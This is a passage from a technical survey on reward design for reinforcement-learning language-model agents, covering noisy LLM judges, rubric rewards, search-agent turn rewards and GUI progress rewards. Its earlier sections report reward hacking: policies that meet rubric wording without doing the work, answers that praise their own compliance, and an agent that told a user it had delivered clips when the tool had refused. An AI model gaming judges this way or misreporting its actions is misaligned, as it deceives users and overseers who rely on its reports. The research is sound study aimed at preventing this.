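Normalization can still magnify any remaining error, just as it magnifies a small milestone reward when every attempt fails. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact yes-or-no rewards.

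Without that division, random errors weaken the signal but don't change its average direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that errors in a yes-or-no reward multiply the average update by

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the chance that the judge passes a failure and ρ⁻ the chance that it fails a success. With rates of 20% and 5%, the agent still gets 75% of the signal.

In practice, though, judges often err more in one direction than the other. When Gandhi and colleagues had the agent's own model recheck GPT-5.4's verdicts, it passed 30.4% of the items that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same size as CM2's judge, wrongly passed 37% of medical criteria and wrongly failed 1%.

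A judge that is equally lenient with every rollout does little harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The agent can exploit the judge's leniency, however, if changing what it writes makes the judge more lenient.

### Meeting the wording without doing the work

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this as they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly passed by the training judge that all three stronger models rejected. For medical criteria, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

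In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. This is a reason to keep checklist items small, as CM2 does. If two requirements should count only when both are met, a designer can have them judged separately and multiply the scores.

A better judge can't make up for what a checklist leaves out. Even when training used the strong judge, models that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the ones from before training. The answers from after training were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

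The policy can also learn to praise its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. The researchers measured this effect by regrading such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps to monitor training. The paper proposes randomly leaving out some criteria as a remedy.

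These experiments used single answers, and there is less evidence for tool-using agents. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a style check stopped this. In an early run of Bank-World, a Gemini model split a $204 credit into two payments because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The split did no harm, but the agent chose it to suit an imagined grader.

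An agent may also report a success that never happened. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to make a judge pass fewer failed rollouts by refining its rubric against rollouts with known outcomes, in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. On τ-bench, the rate of false passes fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three rollouts.

A judge that sees only the conversation cannot verify some of what the agent says it did. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives its judge a program's comparison of the database before and after the rollout. A judge with only the transcript did worst of the three kinds of checking the paper tried in training. *Agents' Last Exam* rejects any task that can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judgments account for 11.53%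 of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

Checking only the final state leaves the opposite gap, since an agent can misreport what it did without losing reward. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two rollouts in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. One agent admitted the error, while the other told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the program did not check what the agents said. A checklist item on truthful reporting, judged against the log of tool calls, would have distinguished the two.

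## How can a search or research agent be rewarded before its final answer?

A checklist usually needs a judge to mark it. But if the trainer already knows the answer to a factual question, a program can measure the search's progress without a judge, by checking which documents the agent has found or how close the agent has come to the answer.

Suppose a customer asks which city the maker of the Alder chair is based in. This is a two-hop question, because the agent must find out who makes the chair and then where that company is. On its first turn, the agent searches for the chair and finds the maker, Norholm, on a product page. On its second turn, it repeats the search and gets the same documents. On its third turn, it searches for Norholm and finds the city, Aarhus, in a company profile. An outcome reward of 1 for answering "Aarhus" credits all three searches equally, including the wasted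 second one.

Four intermediate rewards would treat the searches like this:

| Reward | Turn 1: finds the maker | Turn 2: repeats the search | Turn 3: finds the city | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents found | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Labelled documents |
| New evidence less repetition | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Labelled documents |
| Rise in the answer's log-probability | 0.92 | 0 | 2.77 | The answer |
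| Rise in a draft answer's score | 0 | 0 | 1 | The answer |

### Finding the labelled documents

Collections of multi-hop questions often mark the documents that support each answer. The simplest retrieval reward is the share of them that the agent finds for the first time on turn t:

r_t = (supporting documents first found on turn t) / (all supporting documents)

The product page and the company profile are the two supporting documents here, so each earns 0.5.

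Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, give partial credit for similar documents and subtract a penalty for repetition:

r_t = (1/n) Σ_i max(c_i − m_i, 0) − P_t

Here n is the number of supporting documents, and c_i is the similarity between supporting document i and the closest document retrieved on this turn. m_i is the highest value of that similarity from earlier turns, and P_t is the share of this turn's documents that the agent had already retrieved. The program measures similarity by shared words, with more weight on rare ones.

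The gains over a whole rollout can't exceed 1, because only an improvement on the previous best counts, but the total penalty has no limit. A single fully repeated search subtracts 1, as much as the agent could gain by finding everything. In the table, the three rewards add up to zero, the same as for an agent that found nothing relevant and repeated nothing, though the reward for the final answer still distinguishes the two agents.

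StepSearch trains with PPO rather than GRPO. The table shows average word overlap with the correct answer (F1, out of 100) on four sets of multi-hop questions. The 7-billion-parameter versions also earned a reward for using search terms like those GPT-4o had written for each sub-question.

| Reward for each search | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| New evidence only | 38.6 | 41.2 |
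| Repetition penalty only | 28.3 | 43.3 |
| Both | 39.9 | 46.0 |

Each model did best with both the reward for new evidence and the penalty. The reward accounted for nearly all of the smaller model's gain, but it did not help the larger model without the penalty. Each setting has only one result, so some of this may be noise.

Both retrieval rewards depend on the right documents being labelled, and the labels are rarely complete. Suppose the agent's first search finds a newspaper article that names Norholm as the chair's maker and says Norholm is based in Aarhus, which is enough to answer the question. The article isn't labelled, so the simple reward gives the agent 0. If the article's similarity to each labelled document is 0.3, StepSearch gives the agent 0.3, compared with 1 for an agent that finds both labelled pages in two searches. Training then favours the slower route. Retrieval rewards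 also credit a document for appearing in the results, whether or not the agent reads it.

Labelling facts instead of documents avoids some of this. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* uses the names and other entities behind each generated question to distinguish near misses from complete failures. An agent that identified Norholm but gave the wrong city could then earn partial credit, regardless of where it found the name.

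### Measuring the probability of the right answer

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, including the correct answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, reward each search for raising that probability:

r_t = log π(a | q, o_≤t) − log π(a | q, o_≤t−1)

Here a is the correct answer, q is the question, o_≤t is everything in the rollout up to turn t, and π is the policy in training. The log-probability is averaged over the answer's tokens. In the chair example, suppose the model gives "Aarhus" a probability of 2% before searching, 5% after reading the name Norholm, still 5% after the repeated search, and 80% after reading the company profile. The rewards are log(5/2) = 0.92, 0, and log(80/5) = 2.77.

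Because of the logarithm, raising the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% earns as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. This helps the first hop, which would otherwise earn only 0.03, compared with 0.75 for the last. The newspaper article would also earn full credit, since any source that makes the answer more likely is rewarded.

IGPO normalizes these gains separately from the outcome reward, then credits each turn with its own reward and all later ones. It adds less than 0.02% to training time, because the model can score the answer at every turn in a single pass. When every rollout in a group gives a wrong answer, the gains usually still differ, so the agent can still learn from that group.

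Wang, Dai and colleagues trained two models to search the web with Google, using 16 rollouts of up to ten turns for each question. The table shows the models' average F1 scores on three sets of mostly single-hop questions and four sets of multi-hop ones.

| Reward | 3B, single-hop | 3B, multi-hop | 7B, single-hop | 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 40.5 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
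| Information gain only | 38.5 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 53.4 | 45.6 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

With both models, information gain alone scored higher than the outcome reward on every multi-hop set and lower on every single-hop set. This fits the idea that crediting individual turns matters most when an answer takes several steps. Over all seven sets, combining the rewards raised the average from 32.3 to 48.9 for the smaller model and from 51.9 to 60.2 for the larger.

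The formula leaves agents at least one way to game the information gain. The rollout includes the agent's written reasoning, so a lucky guess there raises the probability of the right answer even if the search found nothing. Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude from the middle row that agents can't game the information gain, since training on it alone didn't collapse.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) closes this gap by calculating the probability from only the question and the retrieved evidence. A frozen copy of the original model calculates it, so the reward for a given document doesn't drift as the policy changes. The agent has at most three turns and chooses what to read from a fixed set of documents.

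Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. Its F1 score started at 0.252. With GRPO and an outcome reward, it reached 0.430 after 50 training steps, then fell to zero as the model's output became garbled. With CIGPO, it rose to 0.518 by step 200. Rollouts with correct answers had an average total gain of 4.06, compared with 2.10 for wrong answers in a valid format, although Dou notes that easier questions might explain the difference.

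By the end of the GRPO run, every rollout received the same penalty of −2 for invalid formatting. This explains why the model couldn't recover, but not why invalid outputs rose from 21% to 90% between steps 50 and 100. Groups contained only two rollouts, which makes ties unusually common, and each method had only one run. Late in CIGPO's training, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0% even as F1 rose.

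Other methods change what is compared or which model makes the comparison. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with random ones, which removes any gain that would come from adding any text. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* groups the model's possible answers by meaning, so the reward depends less on exact wording. *TIPS* uses a teacher model's probability of the answer as the potential in potential-based shaping. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved exact-match accuracy by 11.8% relative to PPO.

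*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain mainly to decide which unfinished rollouts to continue. Promising searches get more continuations. Completed searches receive an ordinary outcome reward, and abandoned ones are scored by their information gain. The method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8% with a larger one.

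### Scoring a draft answer after every turn

Instead of asking how likely the correct answer is, a trainer can make the agent answer early and mark the result. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, do this in a system called M-ASK. One 7-billion-parameter model plays five roles. It plans and makes a first guess, searches, summarizes the documents, updates a short record of findings, and answers. During training, it drafts an answer after every search, and the reward is the change in that draft's F1 score:

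r_t = F1(a_t, y) − F1(a_{t−1}, y)

Here a_t is the draft after turn t and y is the correct answer. The searching, summarizing and updating roles share this reward. The planning and answering roles earn the F1 score of their own answers. Choosing to stop earns 0, so the agent should stop when it expects that more searching won't help.

In the chair example, the draft is wrong until the agent finds the company profile, so finding the maker earns no immediate reward. That step gets credit only because PPO passes later rewards back to earlier turns. Without discounting, the rewards from turn t onward add up to the final score minus the previous draft's score. For the three roles that share this reward, it therefore affects the timing of credit but not which searches are best.

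M-ASK averaged an F1 score of 50.1 on seven question sets, compared with 43.9 for Search-R1, which trains a single agent on the outcome alone. Chen and colleagues then trained M-ASK with only the final outcome reward, shared by all five roles.

| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| M-ASK | 58.6 | 43.7 |
| M-ASK without turn rewards | 54.7 | 28.5 |
| Search-R1 | 54.9 | 35.6 |

Removing the turn rewards lowered M-ASK's score by 3.9 points on single-hop questions and 15.2 on multi-hop ones. Without them, M-ASK did worse on multi-hop questions than a single agent trained on the outcome (last row), so part of the multi-hop drop seems to come from dividing the work among five roles with no signal to show which of them succeeded. Removing the turn rewards also took away the answering role's practice on drafts.

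By step 1,000, training had collapsed in nine of ten Search-R1 runs but in none of the ten M-ASK runs. But M-ASK also keeps its text much shorter, and Chen and colleagues don't separate the effect of shorter text on stability from the effect of the rewards.

### The same rewards under equal conditions

Each of these papers used its own search engine, training questions and settings. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) put four methods into the same software and trained them on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions. Search-R1 used only the outcome reward, GiGPO compared actions taken from similar states, Tree-GRPO compared branches with a shared beginning, and IGPO used information gain. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on five sets of questions. The "native" format for tool calls is the one the model's developers trained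 it to use, and the "simple" format marks searches with plain tags.

| Model and tool-call format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | **49.49** | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | **45.20** | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple | 42.40 | **45.44** | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | **41.26** |
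| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple | **45.52** | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The outcome reward had the best average in three of the five settings, and IGPO had the best in none. The outcome reward ranked last in one of the other two settings and second to last in the other, so it isn't a safe choice everywhere. Changing the tool-call format moved the Qwen3-8B outcome result by seven points, more than most changes of reward did.

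IGPO's results varied the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, gives unreliable probabilities for the correct answer, so a reward based on them is mostly noise. The base model trained with IGPO searched exactly once per question. It scored best of the four methods on PopQA, where one search is usually enough, but got only 6.9% right on MuSiQue, which needs several.

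These results contradict the IGPO paper, where the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model scored 8.3 points higher with IGPO than with GRPO. Zhao and colleagues used a local copy of Wikipedia instead of Google, eight rollouts instead of 16, and at most four turns instead of ten. Their comparison was also not quite equal, because Search-R1 was rewarded for exact matches, which the test measured, while IGPO kept its outcome reward for word overlap.

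Information gain may not reliably prevent collapse. In a longer experiment in the same study, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the agents went through the 9,000 questions five times. The outcome-trained agent scored 46.3% and the IGPO agent 14.6%.

### When the search engine lacks the answer

Missing documents mattered about as much as the reward. Many researchers train search agents on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Zhao and colleagues found that it lacked 295,331 supporting documents. The agent couldn't retrieve all the evidence it needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions.

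A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, but the outcome-trained model answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory. In 866 groups some attempts were right and others wrong, so training rewarded whatever searches happened to come before a correct guess. A reward for finding labelled documents would fail differently on these questions, because no search could earn it in full.

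Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and trained all four methods again. On the repaired collection, the retrained agents scored 2.1 to 5.8 points higher than agents trained on the old one. They conclude that the documents matter more than the training method. That holds for the best three methods, which were within 2.3 points of one another after the repair, but the gap between the best and worst was 4.9 points. The repair also moved the outcome reward from third place to first. When they instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of collection changed scores by about one point at most.

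### Better searches or more repetitive ones

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the trained Qwen3-8B agents had learned to search well, which accuracy doesn't show. They ran the agents on 2,000 new questions with labelled documents. Before each search, they asked the untrained model what it would search for, given the same history. They compared the two searches on recall (the share of supporting documents found) and on the share of results that repeated earlier ones.

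| Method | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Repetition, trained | Repetition, untrained | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 2.00 |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% | 1.67 |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% | 3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 2.05 |

GiGPO improved recall by almost ten points but made searches slightly more repetitive. The outcome reward made searches less repetitive, but the agent found fewer labelled documents each time. The three methods that assign credit within a rollout all increased repetition.

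The untrained model repeated 36% when it took over at the same points, close to IGPO's 40%, so most of the repetition comes from searching a third time, when there is less left to find. The repetition did no obvious harm to accuracy, since IGPO answered 66.1% of these questions correctly, the most of the four.

Zhao and colleagues think that IGPO encourages extra searches because every search can earn a reward, and these rewards dominate when the final answer is wrong. They didn't test this explanation, and it is less certain because IGPO subtracts the group's average gain, so a search that adds nothing is penalized whenever that average is positive. They think GiGPO favours short rollouts because discounting gives more credit to actions near the end.

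Like a retrieval reward, the recall test counts good sources as misses if nobody labelled them, so its figures could understate how well the outcome-trained agent learned to search. The questions were also easy compared with real research, since agents could almost always answer them within eight searches.

### Rewarding a report that has no single answer

None of the answer-based rewards works when someone asks for a report, because there is no short text whose probability or score the trainer can track. Two simple measures take their place:

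coverage = (expected facts in the report) / (all expected facts)

support = (cited claims that their sources back up) / (all cited claims)

A report needs both support and coverage, since one well-sourced claim gives perfect support but almost no coverage, and a list of every expected fact with invented citations gives full coverage but almost no support. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests reports on rare genetic diseases with measures like these, using facts listed by experts. Such lists cost too much to write for thousands of training questions, so training mainly uses rubrics written by a language model.

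An LLM judge marks each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the shop asks for a report on which chair materials last longest. The rubric gives 2 points for comparing wear tests, 1 for repair costs and 1 for the limits of the evidence, and takes off 1 for copying sources word for word. One report covers the tests fully and repair costs partly, but ignores the limits and copies its sources. It scores (2 + 0.5 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.375.

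Part of the rubric changes during training:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for the question, and a language model writes permanent items from the results.
2. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the reports in the group, along with their searches. It writes new items for useful findings that the rubric lacks and for bad habits.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the reports.
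4. The system drops new items on which every report scored the same, and keeps those that separate the reports most.

Like the new items in DRACO, the changing items keep the rubric from becoming too easy. But they depend on what the agent has already found. An important wear test is unlikely to become an item if the initial search and every report in the group missed it. The rubric also keeps the items that separate reports most, which may not be the most important ones.

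Shao and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate reports by GPT-5, then trained it with these rewards. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four benchmarks from 54.5 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 they report for OpenAI's Deep Research. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on a test of scientific literature reviews that also scores citations.

The changing items account for only a small part of this. Models trained with only the initial items scored at most two points lower, though the gap was growing. Both versions beat a random reward. A strong judge wasn't essential either. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 59.6 with the GPT models and 58.3 when the original 8-billion-parameter model wrote the items and scored the reports.

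Basing the rubric on a web search helped a little. After 500 training steps with a fixed rubric, the average score across the four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with items based on search results, to 55.6 with items the model wrote from memory, and to 54.8 with one general instruction for every question. Nearly all of the improvement was on the scientific benchmark. With the search-based items, scores on two of the other three benchmarks fell slightly, perhaps because training used only scientific questions.

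The system also has a separate reward for citations that support their claims. An agent can earn it by copying retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence always matches its source. Shao and colleagues give such copying as an example of what the negative items can catch. When they switched the citation reward off partway through a run, performance was about the same, so the rubric seems to have produced most of the gain. A higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better benchmark scores, so they couldn't use the reward alone to decide when to stop training.

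## How is progress through websites and apps rewarded?

A shop may give an agent no tools to call, only the website its staff use. The agent sees a screenshot or text version of each page and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. Researchers call this a GUI (graphical user interface) agent. Finding one order may take several clicks, and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of whole rollouts as 50 to 200 steps.

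### What leaves a trace

A program can read a page's address, its structure and the contents of its forms, as well as any files or database rows that the agent has changed. During training, it can also inspect data that never appears on the agent's screen. For the exchange, the checks might look like this:

| Step | What a program can check | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer | The customer's page is open | Whether the agent compared the names |
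| Retrieve the order | The order's page is open | Whether the agent noticed the delivery date |
| Find the replacement | The price filter is set and the chair's page is open | Whether the agent compared the chairs |
| Submit the exchange | The database has the correct new row | Whether the agent guessed |

A program can detect that an agent opened the right page, but not whether the agent read it. For example, an agent may open an order page and miss that the chair a customer ordered hasn't arrived. The mistake becomes visible only when the agent submits an exchange that the shop's rules forbid.

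Hu and colleagues argue that websites and apps suit reinforcement learning because they offer objective evidence of success, though this is truer at the end of a task than in the middle. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most clicks and menu choices can't be checked automatically, because their value depends on what the agent does next. The main methods for rewarding progress therefore use language models for at least part of the scoring, and their results depend on how well those models judge.

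### ProgRM: key steps that successful rollouts share

*PROGRM* (2025) trains a progress estimator on rollouts that agents have already produced:

1. Collect the successful rollouts of a task and group similar ones, since a task may have several good routes.
2. In each group, find the longest sequence of actions that the rollouts have in common, in the same order but not necessarily back to back. This sequence is the group's recipe.
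3. Match every rollout, including failed ones, to the recipe that it completes most fully. The matching actions are its key steps.
4. Label each key step with its position in the recipe divided by the recipe's length. Other steps keep the label of the key step before them.
5. Train a language model to predict these labels from the task, the actions so far and the current screen.

If p_t is the predicted progress at step t, the reward is the gain:

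r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

Suppose two agents both find the customer, open the order, find the replacement and submit the exchange, but one also scrolls down and the other reads a help page first. The recipe is the four steps they share. An agent that finds the customer, opens the returns policy, opens the order and then gives up gets labels of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With an accurate estimator, its rewards are the increases in progress, which are 0.25, 0 and 0.25. As with other milestones drawn from successful rollouts, a key step may just be a habit that successful agents share, such as closing a cookie notice.

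The experiments used 150 test tasks in an Android app for WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. Both the agent and the estimator started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the agent first learned to imitate successful rollouts. The app supplies its own milestone rewards, so the researchers could train a second estimator on labels from them. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether the whole rollout succeeded.

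| Reward | Tasks completed | Average error in progress at key steps | Accuracy in judging success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 56.0% | – | – |
| Outcome reward model | 58.7% | 0.171 | 73.3% |
| ProgRM, labels from shared steps | 59.3% | 0.126 | 90.7% |
| ProgRM, labels from the app's milestones | 62.0% | 0.036 | 94.0% |

ProgRM beat the outcome model by one task when its labels came from shared steps and by five when they came from the app's milestones. The two versions differ only in their labels, so the weak part of the shared-steps version seems to be its label estimator, not the agent.

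In some tasks, the agent must find an article and then do something with it, such as giving it a thumbs-up. Success on these tasks fell from 84.3% after imitation to 82.4% with shared-step labels and 78.4% with the outcome model, but rose to 88.2% with the app's milestones. These changes amount to one to three tasks each, but the researchers also read the rollouts and found agents giving a thumbs-down instead, which both of the weaker reward models sometimes scored highly.

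The comparison doesn't show how ProgRM would perform against a reliable outcome reward, because no agent was trained on the app's own success signal. The outcome model wrongly passed 22% of rollouts, while the two ProgRM estimators wrongly passed 7.3% and 1.3%. The increases in ProgRM's progress estimate add up to its final estimate, so some of its advantage may come from judging the final result better rather than from giving credit along the way.

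Rewarding the gain over three steps instead of one lowered success from 62.0% to 54.0%. Longer training with the app's milestones raised success to 67.3%, but the outcome model was not trained longer for comparison.

Tasks that depended on reading remained hard. The version with shared-step labels completed only 15% of tasks that required answering a question from an article, compared with 69.5% of navigation tasks. Yet it earned nearly as much milestone reward from the app on the question tasks (1.99 points) as on the navigation tasks (2.14), which suggests that it often found the article but answered badly. The researchers say the imitation stage weakened the model's general language ability.

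### ADMIRE: milestones that change during training

Milestones drawn from old rollouts can become outdated as the agent improves. ADMIRE, the method in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, has a language model write milestones from one successful rollout and revise them when the agent finds a better route. For example, if the agent learns to use a search bar instead of scrolling through a long list, the milestones are updated to reflect the search.

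A text encoder compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If their similarity s_t exceeds a threshold, the agent has reached that milestone and the method moves on to the next one. The reward then depends on whether the rollout succeeded. In a successful rollout, only the actions that reach milestones earn extra reward, equal to s_t. In a failed one, every action earns

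R_t = k/K + ζ s_t

Here k is the number of milestones that the rollout reached, K is the total and ζ is a fixed weight. The second term applies only to actions that reach a milestone. ADMIRE multiplies these rewards by a weight that shrinks during training and adds them to the outcome reward.

If an exchange fails after three of four milestones, every action in it earns at least 0.75 (k/K) before weighting, including the one that entered the wrong item number. The reward is mostly a score for the whole rollout, with a small bonus for particular actions. In the ablations, removing the k/K term from failed rollouts hurt performance most, and adding it to successful ones also hurt performance. Keeping the weight constant did not.

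The main test was AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps. MobileMiniWob++, which the agents didn't train on, measured how well their training carried over to other tasks.

| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Step-by-step scores | 27.5% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
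| Fixed milestones written by people | 28.4% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 61.1% |

The base models were Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. ADMIRE beat the outcome reward in every column, and also in ALFWorld and WebShop. Updating the milestones clearly helped the smaller model. For the larger one, fixed milestones did worse on AndroidWorld and better on MobileMiniWob++, and the two averages differ by only 0.4 points. The MobileMiniWob++ result contradicts the paper's claim that updated milestones won in every setting. The more dependable advantage of updated milestones is that nobody has to write them.

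There is also little evidence for ADMIRE's reported strength on hard tasks. The larger model completed 14.3% of hard tasks without training, 9.5% after training on outcomes and 19.0% with ADMIRE. Those percentages are consistent with three, two and four tasks out of 21.

Comparing text is also a weak way to verify a milestone. "Select the black chair" and "select the white chair" may be similar enough to match, and a description of an action doesn't prove that the action worked. Because the milestones have a fixed order, an agent that skips an optional customer lookup gets no credit for later milestones until ADMIRE updates the list.

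### MiRA: subgoals from a language model

ProgRM and ADMIRE need successful rollouts before they can define milestones, whereas MiRA starts from a language model's interpretation of the task. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) introduced MiRA in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and later revised the work as *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026).

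Gemini-2.5-Pro sees the instruction and the starting page and divides the task into a fixed number of subgoals, usually four. It also checks which subgoals the agent has reached at each step. In successful rollouts, the method labels progress so that it rises in a straight line from one subgoal to the next. A second model, P, learns to predict these labels, and the agent's reward becomes

r_t′ = r_t + α[P(s_{t+1}) − P(s_t)]

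where r_t is the outcome reward and α is 0.3.

Suppose the agent opens the order on step 5 and finds the replacement on step 9. Its progress labels rise from 0.5 to 0.75 over those four steps, so each step earns about 0.019 if P is accurate. ProgRM would give nothing for the first three steps and 0.25 for the last. MiRA's smoother reward credits useful clicks before the replacement is found, but it credits pointless scrolling equally. To limit this, Wang and colleagues exclude long rollouts and those with repeated actions from the estimator's initial training data.

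The first paper described the subgoal reward as guaranteed not to bias the agent against its real objective. The revision says this classical guarantee doesn't apply, because the formula leaves out the discount factor and the method trains its estimate of future success only on final outcomes.

### Planning at run time and training

Wang and colleagues also used subgoals without training the model. At each step, Gemini-2.5-Pro checked which subgoals it had completed and used this to plan its next action. This raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks, from 23.0% to 32.1%.

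The MiRA result is for a different model, Gemma3-12B, which receives no subgoals after training. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but most of that gain came from imitation training, which brought the model to 30.9% before MiRA's reward had any effect.

The first paper's abstract compares MiRA's 43.0% with 38.4% for WebRL, an earlier method that trains on final outcomes and chooses new tasks based on the agent's failures. (The results table gives 38.8%.) That WebRL result came from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3-12B with WebRL for the same number of rounds, it scored 35.1%, so MiRA leads by 7.9 points in a fair comparison. On the full WebArena, with 812 tasks, MiRA scored 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%.

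Removing the progress estimator brought MiRA down to about 35%, which supports crediting the reward for the gain. But changing the formula for updating the policy, with the progress reward still in place, brought it down to about 33%. The weight on progress mattered as well, as a separate and shorter experiment found:

| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

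A weight of 0.5 was worse than no progress reward. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks in this experiment as a held-out validation set, but each of the five percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, so the team may have chosen the weight using the benchmark's own test tasks. That would make the 43.0% slightly too high.

The subgoals were an imperfect measure of success. Of the rollouts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. The checker marked every subgoal complete in only 60% of all successful rollouts, so in the rest the agent took another route or the checker missed a completed subgoal. The estimator also learns only from successful rollouts, although it must score failed ones during training.

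The share of failures in which the agent got stuck partway fell from about 33% with imitation alone to 21% after MiRA training. But a larger share, about 31%, came from stopping with the wrong answer or in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge of final success, which often accepted the right final page without checking the details of the answer.

### Judging clicks in groups

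All three methods compare what the agent does with a list of expected steps. An agent that takes another good route may get too little credit, and a click that opens a menu has no clear value until the agent chooses something from it. Shang and colleagues address both problems by deriving each rollout's subgoals from the rollout itself.

After a rollout ends, an LLM judge reads the agent's written reasoning and divides its actions into consecutive groups, each with one purpose. The judge then scores every action, taking into account the later actions and screens in its group. It also scores the group for how well it achieved its purpose and helped the whole task, and revises that score after seeing all the groups. The reward for an action is

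r = r_action (0.1 + 0.9 r_group)

Suppose the agent clicks the price filter on the chair page, and the judge gives the click 0.8. The click earns 0.8 if the agent goes on to find a cheaper chair and the group scores 1, but only 0.08 if the agent goes off task and the group scores 0.

The method normalizes these rewards separately from the outcome and adds them with a weight of 0.5. Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 75 tasks from OSWorld, which uses a real desktop environment. They tested it on 140 tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and a spreadsheet, including the 75 training tasks.

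| Reward | Average success over three tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% |
| Outcome only | 30.4% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge, an earlier step-by-step judge | 31.4% |
| Outcome and grouped scores | 34.5% |

The grouped scores improved on the outcome reward by 4.1 points, but the standard deviation between tests was 5 to 6 points for each trained agent. All three tests of an agent used the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

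The evidence that grouping helps the judge is clearer. The judge was right on 81.2% of steps that people had labelled as good or bad. Its accuracy fell to 75.4% with the whole rollout in one group, and to 73.4% with fixed windows of five screenshots. The same judge model with a standard prompt scored 67.3%.

The judge was still unreliable. On a benchmark that labels every step, it caught 57.0% of the agents' mistakes, and only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were real mistakes. An agent trained on these scores would often lose credit for good clicks and gain it for bad ones, which may explain why a much better judge produced only a modest gain in success.

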